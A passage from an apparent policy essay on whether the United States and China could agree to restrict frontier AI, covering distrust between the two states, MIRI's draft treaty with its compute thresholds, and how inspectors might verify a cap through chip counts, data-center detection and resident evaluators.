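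China has also proposed international institutions. Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, calling for a larger role for developing countries and opposing the use of technological monopolies to hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. At a conference there a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South (Asia Times (2026)).

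These proposals would give more countries a say, but they would also bring China customers and influence, much as the American plan to export AI is meant to do for the United States. They concentrate on access, standards and shared principles. Xi has not publicly offered to cap the capability of Chinese models in return for an American cap. His support for human control of AI is welcome, but it commits him to little until "human control" is defined.

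Chinese state media exaggerated when they called Dario Amodei's September proposal an American plot to contain China, since Amodei also wanted to slow his own company. But he wanted to keep the American lead and to approach authoritarian governments last, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the proposal would reduce the risks of AI but keep China in second place.

Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of Washington's interest in talks. Asia Times reports that they attributed it to American fear of falling behind and predicted that the United States would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. That prediction came true three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on remote access to chips. Scholars at Fudan University (2026), however, considered the long-term prospects for cooperation promising after the May summit.

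### Would either country keep its word?

Many Americans argue, with some evidence, that China would sign an agreement and then break it. In 2015 Xi promised President Barack Obama that China would not hack American companies to steal trade secrets for Chinese companies. Such attacks fell for a while, but in late 2018 a senior American intelligence official said China was well outside the agreement. China also bought less than 60% of the American exports it had promised to buy over two years under the January 2020 trade deal, though the pandemic disrupted trade. Kratsios also accuses Moonshot of getting banned Nvidia chips through Thailand.

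The CFC-11 case is evidence that agreements between rival states can work. Chinese factories broke the rules, foreign scientists caught them, and the Chinese government then enforced the agreement. These violations were harder to deny than the hacking that American investigators found, because anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas in the air.

China also has reason to doubt the United States. Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He also repealed Biden's AI order, so a Chinese negotiator has to consider whether an American promise would last beyond the next election. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes the result in its headline: each country sees the other as the problem.

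Mutual distrust doesn't rule out an agreement. The Americans who negotiated the nuclear test ban did not trust Khrushchev. But distrust is a reason to prefer agreements that each side can verify and that would do little harm to one side if the other withdrew.

### Proposals for a joint restriction

Some proposals would only build the tools to slow AI development, while others would ban the most advanced AI outright. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments could decide later whether to use the tools to slow development. Without such tools, even two governments that wanted to slow down might not dare to.

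The *Statement on Superintelligence* goes much further and calls for a prohibition. Its signatories included Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, so the idea has some support in both countries. But the statement is only one sentence long and doesn't specify what counts as superintelligence, who would enforce the ban, or what happens if a country refuses.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, tries to answer those questions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main rules:

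- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 calculations. Smaller runs above 10^22 are legal under monitoring.
- Owners must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, including research on more efficient training.

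The limit of 10^24 is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and roughly a twentieth of the computation Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing models, but the limit would come close to a complete ban on frontier AI because no company could train a new model on anything like today's scale.

If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second during training, sixteen of them would need 18 days to reach 10^22 calculations and almost five years to reach 10^24, so an unregistered cluster could not complete a forbidden run in a useful time. A hundred such clusters working together could reach 10^24 in 18 days. Slow connections between them would make that much harder in practice, but engineers keep improving ways to train over long distances, which is one reason the draft would restrict research.

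The research ban is the draft's most troubling feature. An efficient training method may be only a few pages of mathematics, which are harder for a government to find than a building full of chips. To enforce the ban, governments would have to monitor what scientists write and discuss, in democracies as well as in China. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

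### What inspectors would have to check

Inspections don't have to be perfect. In the earlier game with the larger harm, restricting was the better choice if the rival's chance of cheating was below 37.5%. A government that thought its rival 60% likely to cheat should therefore restrict AI if inspections halved that chance to 30%.

How much there is to inspect depends on what the countries have agreed.

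| Joint restriction | What someone must check | How hard is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Whether a country kept one secret | Hard, but silence gives it little advantage |
| Human control of major military actions | Software inside weapons | Very hard, because an update can change it overnight |
| Testing before release | Whether a company ran the tests properly | Moderate for public models, hard for secret ones |
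| A cap on computing power for training | Number, location and use of chips | Hard, but large violations need large buildings |
| A ban on dangerous research | What scientists are working on | Hardest, since a small team may be enough |

Trump and Xi have so far agreed on the first two. Both agreements are hard to verify but require little of either government. A cap on training would be easier to verify than the promise about weapons, but both countries would have to give up far more.

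### Counting chips

Enforcing any cap on AI training would first require counting the chips. New ones are fairly easy to count at the source, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Huawei's chips are made in China, so foreign inspectors would have to visit factories there as well. Chips already in use are harder to count. SemiAnalysis estimates that China has 750,000 to a million restricted Nvidia chips, and nobody outside the country knows where all of them are.

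A cheater needs few chips. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California's law, takes about 16,000 chips working for six months. That is roughly 2% of 750,000, so a count that missed one chip in fifty would miss enough for a serious violation. A stricter cap requires a more exact count, because a run of 10^24 takes only about 160 chips for six months, or one chip in 4,700.

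Cheating would become easier as AI methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two thirds every year, a cheater who needs 16,000 chips today would need about 5,300 next year and 1,800 the year after. A treaty would need to lower its thresholds over time or, as MIRI proposes, limit the research that improves these methods.

### Inspecting data centers

Satellites can spot the largest data centers by their size, cooling equipment and power lines. A cluster of 16,000 chips draws 24 to 32 megawatts, including cooling, and a country could, with effort, hide it in an existing factory complex. The 160 chips needed for a smaller training run draw no more power than a large office building.

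At declared sites, inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots match it.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips at a site are doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, even if the site has 100,000 chips. This works only if the owner can't tamper with the snapshots, and it can't detect forbidden work at sites the inspectors don't know about.

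A cap on large training runs would also leave a gap for automated research. A data center that runs thousands of copies of an existing model as AI researchers may speed up AI progress without training anything large. To inspectors looking for large training runs, it would look like a data center serving customers. The cap would therefore also have to cover some uses of finished models, and inspectors would need to see what the models were being asked to do.

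Open-weight models also limit what an agreement between rival states could achieve. Thousands of people may already have copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no inspector can recall those copies. A joint pause could stop better models from appearing, but people could keep adapting existing ones.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

People working inside a laboratory can notice things that chips do not record, such as an unannounced model or staff who suddenly stop discussing a project. Amodei has promised outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees, which could test monitoring from inside laboratories within one country.

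Rivals have accepted resident inspectors before. Under the 1987 treaty eliminating American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived for years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. They mainly checked what left through the gates. AI evaluators would need to see the work itself, because a model can be sent out over a cable, while a missile is too large to leave unnoticed.

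That makes spying a much greater worry. American intelligence officials already fear that China will steal the AI companies' work on code-breaking, and they would be very unlikely to admit Chinese evaluators to those companies' offices. DeepSeek and the Chinese government would presumably be just as wary of American evaluators. Both sides might more readily accept evaluators from a third country, or each government could let its rival's inspectors ask agreed questions through equipment that releases only the answers. Engineers would have to convince both governments that the equipment gave accurate answers and leaked nothing else, and neither government has yet agreed to try it.

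Evaluators also can't inspect laboratories they don't know about. To find a secret one, governments would depend on spies, insiders willing to talk, and signs such as unusual purchases of chips and electricity. Pasechnik's defection shows how much one insider can reveal, but it came 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. Because rivals in AI are only months apart, governments would need warning of a violation within weeks.
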